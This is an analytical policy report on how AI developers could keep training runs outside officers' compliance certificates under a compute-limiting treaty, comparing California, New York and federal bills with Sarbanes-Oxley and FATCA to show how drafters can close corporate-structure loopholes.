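# Evading officer certification of AI treaty compliance through subsidiaries, affiliates and offshore entities

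## What an officer's certificate covers and how training can move outside it

In officer certification, a senior officer of a company signs a statement that the company complied with a rule, and faces penalties if the statement is knowingly false. Chief executives and chief financial officers of companies listed in the United States have signed such statements about their accounts since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. An international agreement on artificial intelligence could use the same method. If states agreed to limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, each state could require a senior officer of every AI developer on its territory to certify, under criminal penalty, that the developer had kept within the limit.

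As of December 2026, no international agreement on AI appears to require company officers to certify compliance. The evidence on how such a duty would work comes from AI statutes and bills, chip export controls, sanctions, and tax, securities and pollution law. The same problem arises in each, because a certificate covers a company in the legal sense, which is usually smaller than the business the public knows by that name. What most people call Google, for instance, is a family of companies under a parent named Alphabet. If a training run moves from one company in such a family to another, the signed statement can still be true.

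### From treaty to signature

A treaty binds the states that join it and applies to companies only through national law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft of such a treaty, built around a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Article I obliges each state to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". To do this, a state would need a statute that sets out what its developers may not do. The officer's certificate is part of this national law. A statute requires the signature, an agency files it, and a prosecutor brings charges if the statement is a lie.

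The international body is less directly involved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) assumes that declarations come first, verification then tests them, and enforcement may follow. Nuclear agreements already divide the work this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council.

If a state relied on company certificates to write its own declaration, a subsidiary that no officer had to mention would be missing from the declaration too, without anyone having lied. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises a similar concern, that governments need ways to check foreign and domestic actors without relying on goodwill. Proposals to track chips and inspect data centres aim to provide an independent check.

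A state that has not joined the treaty (a non-party) has no obligations under it, so its government need not require certificates from developers on its soil. Scher and colleagues propose denying non-parties access to AI chips and having members assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against AI development in those states.

### Companies, owners and control

The law treats a company as a person separate from its owners. The House of Lords settled this in English law in *Salomon v Salomon & Co* (1897), when it refused to make Aron Salomon pay his company's debts even though he held all but six of its 20,007 shares. Any body with this separate standing is a legal entity. It owns its property, signs its own contracts and is responsible for its own offences. Its shareholders ordinarily lose no more than they invested, and owning a company that breaks the law does not by itself make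 them guilty.

A parent is a company that controls another company, its subsidiary. Control means the power to direct what an entity does. It usually comes from a majority of the votes, but it can also come from a contract, a right to appoint directors, or a loan that the borrower could not replace. Two entities are affiliates if one controls the other or if the same owner controls both. The company at the top of the chain is the ultimate parent. A consolidated group is a parent and every entity whose accounts it must combine with its own.

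A joint venture belongs to two or more otherwise separate companies. A special purpose entity exists for one task, such as owning a data centre and the debt that paid for it. A shell company has no real business of its own and often hides who is behind it. A nominee holds shares in their own name on behalf of someone else. The beneficial owner is the individual who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if the register names someone else. A large listed company may have no beneficial owner in this sense, because no single shareholder controls it.

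Officers hold their posts in particular entities. The chief technology officer of a parent may have no title in a subsidiary and no access to its computer logs. A signature on behalf of the parent therefore covers only the parent, unless the text of the certificate includes other entities.

### The parts of a certificate

Under a treaty limit of 10^26 operations, a certificate might read: "To my knowledge, between 1 January and 31 December 2027 Company P did not train any model with more than 10^26 operations without authorization." A company could exploit each phrase to keep training outside what the certificate covers.

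The sentence covers only Company P, so it stays true if another company does the training, however close that company is to P. Adding "and its subsidiaries" extends it to companies that P controls, but not to a venture in which P holds a minority stake or a supplier that works only for P.

The certificate covers training, and P has not trained a model if it pays someone else to do so, leases them the computers, hands over its code or buys the finished model. The certificate also needs to define training, because developers train models in stages. Scher and colleagues count as a training run any process that optimizes a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), expressly including fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Their draft bans runs above 10^24 operations and sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 for training after a model's initial training. If a certificate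 defined training more narrowly, the later stages would go unreported.

The certificate covers a calendar year. If the rule counts operations year by year, a run that uses 0.6 × 10^26 before New Year and the same again afterwards stays under the limit in both years, even though it totals 1.2 × 10^26. Companies can also buy and sell entities around the certification date. A developer that sells a subsidiary in December may no longer have to answer for it when the certificate falls due in January, unless the text covers everything the group owned at any time in the year.

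The knowledge standard, set by the words "to my knowledge", protects an honest officer in a large company from prison for a fact that nobody reported, but it also rewards an officer who avoids asking. Drafters can narrow this gap by punishing recklessness or by requiring the signer to make inquiries and record them. California's perjury law partly addresses the problem. Section 125 of the state's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood, but it does not cover a statement qualified by "to my knowledge". The draft by Scher and colleagues removes one question of purpose from the underlying ban by presuming that any unauthorized development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence.

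The penalty can fall on the signer, the company or both. A company can't pay a fine larger than its assets, and a corporate group can put a risky project in an entity that has none. The main advantage of certification is that the signer can be imprisoned whatever assets the company has. This works only if the state can arrest the signer and the statement was false.

### The Californian precedent

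The nearest AI precedent is California's Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and which never became law. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. An early draft required the developer to send an annual certificate, signed by its chief technology officer or a more senior corporate officer, to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 5 June, included the words "under penalty of perjury" in the certification clause. The certificate had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities, give the results of capability testing, and assess the risk that the developer's safety protocol would prove insufficient.

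What a certificate covered depended largely on who counted as the developer. The June text defined a developer as a person that "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, and "person" included joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". A joint venture that trained a model would therefore have been a developer itself, and its own officer could have signed. The words "otherwise has responsibility for" might have reached a parent that directed the work from outside, though no court ever ruled on this. The definition expressly excluded computing clusters, so a company that only owned the machines had nothing to certify as a developer.

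Industry groups attacked SB 1047's perjury clause. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* noted that perjury in California carries a sentence of up to four years and warned that the threat would drive developers from the state. It imagined a developer facing a perjury investigation because its model had written an innocent-looking email for a criminal, and compared this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. But the clause concerned false statements about the developer's own compliance. A better objection is that parts of the bill asked for "reasonable assurance" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities, which is a judgment about the future and uncomfortable to swear to. A certificate about compute limits would ask for a count of operations already performed. An officer can know that count for the company's own machines, so swearing to it becomes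 uncomfortable only when the certificate extends to someone else's.

The version that the California Legislature passed at the end of August 2024 dropped the reference to perjury and made the certificate an annual "statement of compliance" to the Attorney General, signed by an officer of the same rank. But the signer now had to describe how they had verified compliance, including the materials and testing they used and the third parties they relied on, with contact details. For affiliates, this might have been more useful than the threat of perjury, because a signer who had never asked a foreign subsidiary for its logs would have had to submit a description that did not include them. The annual duty applied only while the model, or a derivative that the developer controlled, was in commercial or public use or available for it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so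 no officer ever signed such a statement.

### What exists in December 2026

The law that California did adopt, Senate Bill 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a transparency report for each model they release, but prescribes no particular standard for either, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Violations carry a civil penalty, which the Attorney General enforces. The law uses the same 10^26 threshold, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that affiliates' revenue counts toward whether a developer is large.

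The main federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its reference to future laws as vague.

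In December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the January date, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

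Senior people signed the Accord in person, which makes it look like officer certification. But they signed a promise about future conduct, and no officer has to declare afterwards that the company kept it. The Accord is also unclear about which company the promise covers. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the wording "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which leaves open whose technology a subsidiary's model is. The September reports list Elon Musk's xAI among the signatories, while the White House's December list instead has SpaceX, another company Musk runs. The change matters little for a voluntary pledge, but a criminal charge would have to specify which company the signer had answered for.

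### The routes out

A developer that wants to keep a training run outside its certificate can place the run in one of several kinds of entity. The table covers the case where an officer of the parent signs and the certificate names only the parent.

| Route | How the training leaves the parent | What the signer may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic subsidiary | A second company in the same country employs the engineers and runs the training | Project records, which stay with the subsidiary's managers; a direct question would usually bring them out |
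| Foreign subsidiary | The same, under another state's law | Logs and staff abroad; local secrecy or data law may stop records from leaving |
| Joint venture | A company that the parent shares with partners runs the training | Whatever the shareholders' agreement gives no right to inspect; the parent's accounts may show the whole venture as one line |
| Special purpose entity | A separate company owns the data centre and its debt, and the parent rents the capacity | Who owns the machines and who else has a claim on them; the parent's books may show only rent and a guarantee |
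| Company held by a nominee | Someone friendly to the parent owns the company on paper, and the parent's money pays for the training | The link itself; the payments may look like a loan, an investment or a consultancy fee |
| Outside contractor | An unrelated firm trains a model to order | How many operations the contractor used, and on what; the signer sees an invoice |

An officer who knows every detail of a foreign subsidiary's training run can still truthfully sign a certificate that does not cover subsidiaries. Extending the certificate to subsidiaries would fix that, but it would do little about a nominee company whose true backer the officer does not know. The certificate would then be false, but the officer would lack the knowledge that makes signing it a crime. That case calls for a duty to inquire, or for investigators who can link the nominee to its backer without the officer's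 help.

A developer can also combine these routes. For example, a joint venture can rent machines from a special purpose entity and hire a contractor to operate them, so that each company holds only part of the record.

### Restructuring and concealment

Most of these structures have ordinary uses. Lenders like a data centre to be owned by a separate company, so that they can seize it without a dispute over the rest of the borrower's business. Partners set up joint ventures to share costs. Governments often want foreign businesses to operate through a local company, and corporate groups place subsidiaries where taxes are low. A developer that openly moves its training into a subsidiary in a non-party state breaks no rule if the certificate covers only the parent. Regulators can see the move and rewrite the certificate in response.

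Concealment depends on a false or hidden fact. For example, a nominee swears that the shares are his own, an undisclosed side agreement gives the parent a say in decisions, or a log records fewer operations than were performed. The rule may already be broad enough to cover these cases, but the officials who apply it lack the facts.

Which entities a certificate covers matters to the signer because perjury requires a false statement, and a misleading one may not be enough. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing had asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had an account in Zurich, which was true but steered the lawyer away from the personal account he had also held. The US Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction, holding that the questioner had to press for a proper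 answer. An officer who certifies accurately for the parent while a subsidiary trains the model is in a similar position, so it is up to whoever drafts the certificate to make it cover subsidiaries.

Many arrangements fall between open restructuring and outright concealment. For example, a developer may set up a subsidiary abroad, with real staff and honest filings, a month after the treaty takes effect and solely because of it. Under the final text of SB 1047, courts were to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated entities jointly liable if they had shaped the corporate structure to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and the structure would, as a result, frustrate recovery of penalties, damages or injunctive relief. This test depends on proving purpose, which is hard when lenders and tax advisers can supply innocent explanations for the same structure. The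 clause also applied only to remedies after the fact, and did not extend the officer's signed statement to any affiliate.

### A worked example

An invented case will help compare certificate designs. In it, a treaty requires authorization for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Five companies are involved, and none has asked for authorization.

| Company | Location | Who owns it | What it does |
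|---|---|---|---|
| P, the parent | Member state | Its own shareholders | Its officer signs the certificate; P itself trains neither model |
| F | Non-party state | P 60%, others 40% | Trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations |
| J, a joint venture | Non-party state | P 40%, F 35%, outsiders 25% | Trains F's model further, with another 0.9 × 10^26 operations |
| D | Either state | Investors unconnected with P | Owns the data centre that F and J use; P leases all its capacity and guarantees its debt |
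| N | Either state | A former employee of P, on paper | Trains a second model with 2 × 10^26 operations on rented computers, with P's money |

F is a plain subsidiary, since P can outvote the other shareholders. J is less clear. P holds only 40% of it but also directs how F votes, which gives P control of 75% of the votes. If the shareholders' agreement lets the outsiders block important decisions, P has less control than that figure suggests. D is an example of control without ownership. It has only one customer, and its lenders rely on that customer's guarantee, so it has little freedom to refuse what the customer asks. N may be a genuine start-up with a generous investor, or it may be a front. That depends on who chooses what N trains and who gets the model, which a share register doesn't record.

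F and J are what they appear to be, so P's use of them is restructuring, whatever its motive. P's use of N is concealment if the former employee holds the shares for P. P's officer could truthfully state on the specimen certificate above that P did not train any model past the limit. In N's case, that statement would be true only in the narrow sense that saved Bronston, and a prosecutor would try to prove that N's training was really P's own.

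F's run stays below the limit, and so does J's if counted alone, but J's final model has been trained with a total of 1.8 × 10^26 operations. A treaty would cover that model if it counted operations per model, but not if it counted them per company or per run. It is unclear whether the final text of SB 1047 would have covered it. The bill covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also one that a developer made by fine-tuning an already covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. J's run is three times the fine-tuning figure, but that provision does not apply because F's model was never covered. J's model would fall under the bill only if a court added F's operations to J's, perhaps by treating the two companies as a "group of persons acting in concert".

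Much lower limits would remove the benefit of splitting the run. Under the ceilings in Scher and colleagues' draft, F's run alone would be 90 times too large, and J's would be 900 times too large.

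## View one: each company certifies only for itself

The narrowest view is that each company should certify only its own training. P's officer would sign for P and F's officer for F. California's and New York's AI statutes already assign duties company by company, as would a federal bill, although none of the three requires an officer to certify compliance.

### The case for separate certificates

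The first argument for this view is fairness to the officer who signs, who risks prison. An officer can question their own company's engineers and order a run to stop, but may have no right to do either at another company, even a closely related one.

American criminal law applies this limit even in its strictest rules for executives. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of Acme Markets, a national food chain, over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended any wrong, but they did have to prove that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the problem. An officer who was powerless to do so has a defence. Park was fined a total of $250, and a statute that threatens prison should require at least as close a link between the signer and the offence.

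The law on parent companies makes a similar distinction. *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) concerned a polluted chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, that a wholly owned subsidiary of CPC International (later renamed Bestfoods) ran from 1965 to 1972. The federal Superfund law makes anyone who "owned or operated" a site at the time of the pollution pay for the clean-up, and the government argued that this included CPC. A unanimous Supreme Court held that a parent is liable only if it operated the plant itself or if a court "pierces the corporate veil". That means ignoring the separation between the two companies, usually because the parent has abused it to commit fraud or something similar.

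Under *Bestfoods*, a parent does not operate a subsidiary's plant by doing what investors normally do, such as monitoring the subsidiary's performance, supervising its budget and setting general policies. When someone holds posts in both companies, courts presume that they act for the subsidiary when they do its business. The parent does operate the plant if, for example, one of its employees with no post at the subsidiary directs the plant's handling of waste. The Court sent the case back for more fact-finding partly because CPC's environmental affairs director, who had no post at the subsidiary, had played a prominent part in managing the plant's toxic risks.

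Under this rule, P would be responsible for F's training run if P's research staff chose the data and supervised the run, but not if P's board only elected F's directors and approved F's budget. The rule fits AI less well than waste disposal, because the computing budget largely determines how big a training run can be. A parent that approves $500 million of computing for a single run has set the quantity that a treaty would limit, while acting as an ordinary investor.

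Separate certificates also seem to cover every training run. The people who start a run work for some company, and if every company that trains a model must have its own signer, every run has a signer who is close to the facts. F's directors keep their duty to F, including to the outsiders who own 40% of it, and no official has to decide whether P controls J.

*Bestfoods* supports this view only as a starting point, however. The Court applied the ordinary rule of company law, which it found the Superfund statute had not displaced. A legislature can expressly make a parent answer for its subsidiaries. Economists have also studied whether subsidiaries polluted more after the ruling, which bears on how companies use the protection it gives.

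### Counting affiliates without binding them

California's SB 53 puts its duties on the "frontier developer". The law currently defines this as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", according to the text in the legal database Counsel Stack. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold determines who has to publish safety documents and report incidents, whereas a treaty would limit training itself.

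The next tier up, "large frontier developer," takes affiliates into account. It covers a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates collectively had annual gross revenues in excess ..." $500 million in the previous calendar year. Suppose a laboratory with $20 million in revenue trains a frontier model, and its parent has revenue of $600 million. The law counts the parent's revenue, so the laboratory is a large developer and must publish a safety framework. The parent has no duties under the statute because it hasn't trained a model. To bind the parent, the statute would have to impose duties on it directly or make the laboratory's officer answer for what the parent does. If another of the parent's subsidiaries trained a second frontier model, that subsidiary would need its own framework, and the laboratory would have no duty to mention it.

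New York took the same approach when it amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, enforcement begins in January 2027, and the amendment replaced New York's earlier compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test. The Assembly version of the amended act, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition of a developer almost word for word. It also requires large developers to disclose their main owners, but the disclosure places no duties on those owners.

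Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four cosponsors. The bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A month later, a cosponsor was reported to be pushing for a September markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, no AI bill that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

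| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | Federal FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is a developer | A person who trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model | The same, but "person" includes a joint venture and a "group of persons acting in concert" | An entity that trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model |
| Whose operations make it a developer | Those the person has used or intends to use | Those the person has used or intends to use | Those behind the model, though the text is unclear if another company performed some of them |
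| What affiliates count towards | $500 million in annual revenue | $500 million in annual revenue | Over 36 months, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending (large), or $5 billion and $10 billion (very large) |
| Who is an affiliate | Anyone linked by direct or indirect control | Anyone linked by direct or indirect control | An entity linked by control "through an intermediary" |

The federal bill requires signatures from outsiders but not from company officers. The lead auditor signs the annual audit report, and the organization that assesses a very large developer must certify that its report is accurate and omits nothing material. If Congress added an officer's certificate to the bill and changed nothing else, the officer would presumably answer only for the "frontier developer".

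The bill's lowest tier has no minimum revenue, which helps the case for separate certificates. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a blog post cross-posted from the Canary Institute, welcomes this feature. A company with no income must still report safety incidents once it trains past the threshold, so a group cannot avoid those duties by putting the training in a subsidiary that earns nothing.

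### A missing word in the federal bill

The heavier duties depend on the definition of "affiliate", which differs between the state laws and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). SB 53 covers any person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person, directly or indirectly". US securities rules have long used a similar formula. The *FRONTIER Act* omits the word "directly" and covers an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", is controlled by another "through such intermediary", or is under common control through it.

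Read literally, the bill's definition of an affiliate leaves out the most ordinary kind, a subsidiary whose shares the parent holds directly. Suppose a parent with $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over three years owns a training company that has $10 million in revenue and spends $900 million. The two are affiliates under SB 53's definition but not under the bill's, so the training company falls below both higher tiers and owes no safety framework, annual audit or registration. If the parent put a holding company between them, it would control the training company through an intermediary, and the training company would become a very large developer. Direct ownership therefore brings lighter duties at no cost to the parent.

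This looks like a drafting mistake. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the tiers as "measured with affiliates". The bill also refers to its numbered definitions by letter, as in "subsection (l)", which suggests that the drafters rearranged the section and did not finish correcting it. A court might read the definition sensibly, but a company could reasonably argue for the literal wording. The mistake matters more because the bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in these areas. The summary lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws targeted, so the bill could replace two sound definitions with a defective one.

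### One model, two trainers

Counting affiliates correctly would not solve the problem of two companies splitting a training run, because the state laws count operations by person. To be a developer under SB 53, a person must have trained a model for which it "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold. If one company uses 0.9 × 10^26 operations and an affiliate continues training the same model with another 0.9 × 10^26, neither meets this test. Neither meets it if they pool their machines for a single run and each supplies half, either. Affiliates' revenue counts towards a developer's size, but their operations do not count towards whether a company is a developer.

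New York's law may catch both arrangements, because it counts a "group of persons acting in concert" as a person, and the group has used all the operations. This wording, which SB 1047 also used, would be awkward to combine with an officer's certificate. A group of companies acting together has no officers, so the statute would have to say who signs.

The federal bill counts operations by model, which is an improvement. If two affiliates pooled their machines, the total for the run would count, and each could be a developer. The bill is less clear about a relay, in which one company trains a model and hands it to another for more training. It adds to the original run any "subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification the developer applies" to an earlier model, but does not specify who "the developer" is when there are two companies.

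The phrase may limit only the later training, so that the original run counts no matter who performed it. The second company's total would then be 1.8 × 10^26, and it would be a frontier developer. Or the drafters may have assumed that one company does all the training, in which case the second company counts only its own 0.9 × 10^26. The sponsors' summary supports the broader count, since it refers to "any subsequent substantial modification" without specifying who makes it.

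Even the broader reading fails if the relay has more than two legs. Suppose the first company uses 0.1 × 10^26 operations and ten others then each add 0.8 × 10^26. Each of the ten counts only the original run and its own contribution, a total of 0.9 × 10^26. The finished model has used 8.1 × 10^26 operations, about eight times the threshold, but no company has crossed it under this reading. Handing over a model means copying its files, so the main cost of each extra leg is setting up another company. Officials could not respond by lowering the threshold, because the bill only allows them to raise it. The Canary Institute post proposes reversing this rule.

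Drafters could close the gap by counting every operation that anyone has performed on a model, and requiring whoever trains it last to certify the total. This would make a signer vouch for another company's work, which separate certificates were meant to avoid. But the demand is modest, because the signer vouches only for the history of a model that their company has accepted. The company can ask for a model's records without controlling the earlier developer, and can refuse any model that arrives without them.

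### How far "initiated the training" reaches

All three texts cover a company that "initiated the training". None defines that phrase, but it might include a parent that ordered a run without performing it.

The state laws suggest that "initiated" serves the narrower purpose of settling when the duties begin. They pair "has trained, or initiated the training of" with "has used, or intends to use", so a finished run goes with operations already performed and a run in progress with operations still to come. On this reading, a company becomes a developer before its training run ends. Even if a parent could "initiate" its subsidiary's run, it would be a developer only if it was also the person who used the computing power or intended to.

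The broader reading is easier to support under the federal bill, which lacks the words "intends to use". A parent that decides F will begin a model and J will finish it could be said to have initiated the training of the finished model. If the law counts the whole model, the parent is then a developer itself, whether or not F or J is treated as part of it.

Proving this would mean showing who made the decision, and *Bestfoods* suggests how a company would defend itself. The company could have F's board approve the run, with P's executives attending as directors of F, and argue that they were acting for F at the time. P's approval of the budget would be ordinary supervision by an investor. "Initiated" also refers to the start of a run, so a parent that took over halfway through and told its subsidiary to double the run might not have initiated anything. SB 1047's phrase "otherwise has responsibility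 for" would have fit that case better.

### The worked example under separate certificates

P's officer can truthfully sign the specimen certificate, because P trained neither model. D has no training to certify.

F and J are in a non-party state, where no law requires them to file a certificate. Moving them to a member state would change little if the form covered only each company's own work. F's and J's officers could each truthfully certify 0.9 × 10^26 operations, and the group would have filed three true certificates while holding a model trained with 1.8 × 10^26 operations. If the form covered the model's whole history, J's officer would have to report the full figure, and J would be in breach.

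Better wording could put some pressure on P's officer without covering any affiliate. If the certificate read "did not train, or initiate the training of", an officer who had planned the relay would take a serious risk by signing. Drafters could also borrow from the federal bill's rule on transparency reports, under which a developer may not knowingly "convey a false impression" about a subject the report must cover. That would address the gap *Bronston* left in perjury law. If P's officer knows that J has just finished P's model, a certificate that P trained nothing may well convey a false impression. Neither change would affect an officer who knew nothing about F and J.

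N's run was twice the limit. If N is in a non-party state, it does not have to file a certificate. If it is in a member state, it does, but a truthful certificate would disclose the breach and a false one would expose N's officer to prison, so N's easiest course is to file nothing. A regulator will notice the missing certificate only if it already knows that N trains models. The federal bill's public register begins with large developers, and N looks like a start-up with no revenue. The Canary Institute post recommends extending the register to the lowest tier and points out that the bill gives officials no power to demand documents.

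The bill might still treat N as P's affiliate, by an accident of drafting, even though it does not treat F as one. If the former employee holds N's shares for P, P arguably controls N through an intermediary. P's revenue and spending would then count towards N's size, and N could have to be audited and registered. But officials could apply that rule only after someone discovered the arrangement, and P's own certificate would give them no reason to look for it.

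## View two: the top parent certifies for the whole group

If each entity certifies separately, P can plan a relay between F and J while every certificate in the group remains truthful. The natural remedy is for the ultimate parent to certify for itself and every entity it controls. P's officer would sign one statement, and the operations of F and J would count toward the same total. Setting up another subsidiary would not help P, because the new company would belong to the group from its first day.

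The case for this view is that the parent usually decides whether frontier training goes ahead, because training needs a great deal of money and many chips, and in most groups the parent supplies both. Under *Bestfoods*, a parent that merely approves a budget is not liable for what its subsidiary does with the money. A group certificate would change that, because the officer who releases the money can withhold it until the subsidiary agrees to hand over its logs. Large groups also already list their entities for their accounts and tax returns, so a regulator could check the certificate against those lists.

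The objection is that this is unfair to the signer. A large group may have hundreds of subsidiaries, and the parent's officer will never have visited most of them. American law has faced this problem with company accounts and with the taxation of money held in foreign banks. In both cases the signer vouches largely for a reporting system, which an officer at the top can build and inspect.

### Sarbanes-Oxley: vouching for the channel

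Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report that their company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the text in the U.S. Code, they state that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue or misleading statement of a material fact and the accounts fairly present the company's condition. Because the last two statements are limited to what the officers know, an officer who was never told about a problem can safely sign all three.

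The next part is harder to sign in ignorance, and it omits the words "based on the officer's knowledge". The officers accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and certify that they designed those controls to bring them material information about the company and its "consolidated subsidiaries" from people inside those entities. The same provision of the U.S. Code requires them to have evaluated the controls within the 90 days before the report and to publish their conclusions. An officer who never arranged for a Singapore subsidiary to report upwards cannot truthfully sign, even if nothing has gone wrong in Singapore.

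For an AI certificate, P's officer would have to arrange for F and J to send P their training logs, check before each filing that the logs had arrived and looked complete, and state the result. An officer who skipped these steps and signed anyway would be lying about P's own procedures, and prosecutors could look for the evidence at P's headquarters.

Section 906 supplies the criminal penalty. It requires each report to carry a second certificate that the report fully complies with the securities laws and fairly presents the company's finances. Under the U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021), an officer who signs knowing this to be false faces up to $1 million in fines and ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the violation is wilful. Section 906 doesn't mention subsidiaries, but the accounts combine their figures with the parent's,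 so false books in a subsidiary can make the parent's certificate false.

The prison terms in Sarbanes-Oxley apply to the section 906 certification, which concerns the accuracy of the report. The statement about controls falls under section 302, which the SEC enforces mainly through civil cases. An AI statute should apply the criminal penalty directly to the statement about controls, because that statement matters more for a compute limit.

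Section 906 also deals poorly with an officer who signs nothing. Its title refers to a "failure" to certify, but its penalties apply to officers who certify falsely. Senator Joe Biden pressed the Justice Department on this point and put its reply on the Senate record in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (Biden, 2003). The department said prosecutors could use existing criminal provisions against executives who fail to file. A treaty statute would do better to make non-filing an explicit offence, since silence was N's easiest course under separate certificates. According to the legal database PolicyRisk, Section 302 expressly prevents a company from escaping the duty to certify by moving its legal home or offices abroad.

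Sarbanes-Oxley was written to protect investors, which limits its use as a model for AI. It covers only companies that file reports with the SEC, so a privately held laboratory may owe no certificate. Its reach also stops at the consolidated group. When the SEC wrote the certification rules in 2002, it accepted that a company's controls over entities outside its accounts could be much more limited. And only information "material" to investors must be passed up to the parent. The $100 million training cost above which SB 1047 applied is about 0.4% of the $26.8 billion in net income that Meta (2026) reported for the first three months of the year. An accountant could reasonably treat a run of that size as too small to matter.

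### FATCA: one bank's failure counts against the rest

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 (FATCA) targets Americans who hide money in foreign banks. A bank becomes a "participating" institution by agreeing with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to identify its American customers and report their accounts. If it refuses, anyone making certain payments to it from the United States must withhold 30%. *FFI agreement* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the duties of these foreign financial institutions (FFIs).

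Each participating bank appoints a responsible officer, who sets up a compliance programme and reviews it periodically. Every three years the officer certifies that the programme is in effect, and that the bank either had no material failures or has dealt with those it had. An officer who knows of an uncorrected failure can instead sign a "qualified" certificate, admitting the failure and committing the bank to fixing it. Sarbanes-Oxley has no close equivalent. A qualified certificate would suit an AI officer whose foreign affiliate refuses to release its logs, because the officer could report the refusal instead of certifying falsely or filing nothing.

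FATCA also measures materiality differently. A financial institution may certify on behalf of investment funds that it sponsors. Under the regulations for these sponsors (eCFR), a failure is material if an employee caused it deliberately or if it resulted from inadequate controls, regardless of the sum of money involved. A compute treaty needs a similar test because it forbids the same runs whether a company is rich or poor.

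The regulations call the group an "expanded affiliated group", meaning a chain of entities under a common parent. A corporation belongs if other members directly own more than 50% of its votes and more than 50% of its value. For a partnership, the test is more than 50% by value of the capital or the profits, and for a trust, more than 50% by value of the beneficial interest. Members' holdings are added together, so a company belongs to the group if the parent owns 30% of it and the parent's subsidiary owns another 25%. An anti-abuse rule disregards changes in ownership, voting rights or legal form made under a plan with a principal purpose of avoiding reporting or withholding.

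Under the group rule, no bank can be a participating institution unless every other bank in its group is participating, exempt, or compliant in some other recognized way. A Swiss bank with perfect records could therefore lose its status because a sister bank elsewhere refused to cooperate. If the group received $1 billion a year in payments subject to the rule, it could lose $300 million of that. This gives the parent a strong reason to bring the uncooperative bank into compliance, sell it or close it.

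Local law forbade some banks to comply with the rule. Until the end of 2016, such a bank could register as a "limited" institution without disqualifying its affiliates. In return, it had to identify its account holders, keep records and present itself to payers as non-participating. It generally could not open accounts for Americans or take over such accounts from other members of its group. A treaty could set similar terms for an affiliate in a country whose law blocks inspection. The affiliate would be allowed to carry on its other business but not to accept models, chips or research staff from the rest of the group.

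Once that transitional status expired, the strict rule would have cut off whole groups because of one country's secrecy law. Intergovernmental agreements mostly prevented this, because the regulations let their terms override the group rule and the United States has signed them with more than 100 jurisdictions. FATCA's history suggests that states will negotiate to weaken an all-or-nothing rule once it threatens their own banks. They would probably do the same for their own AI companies.

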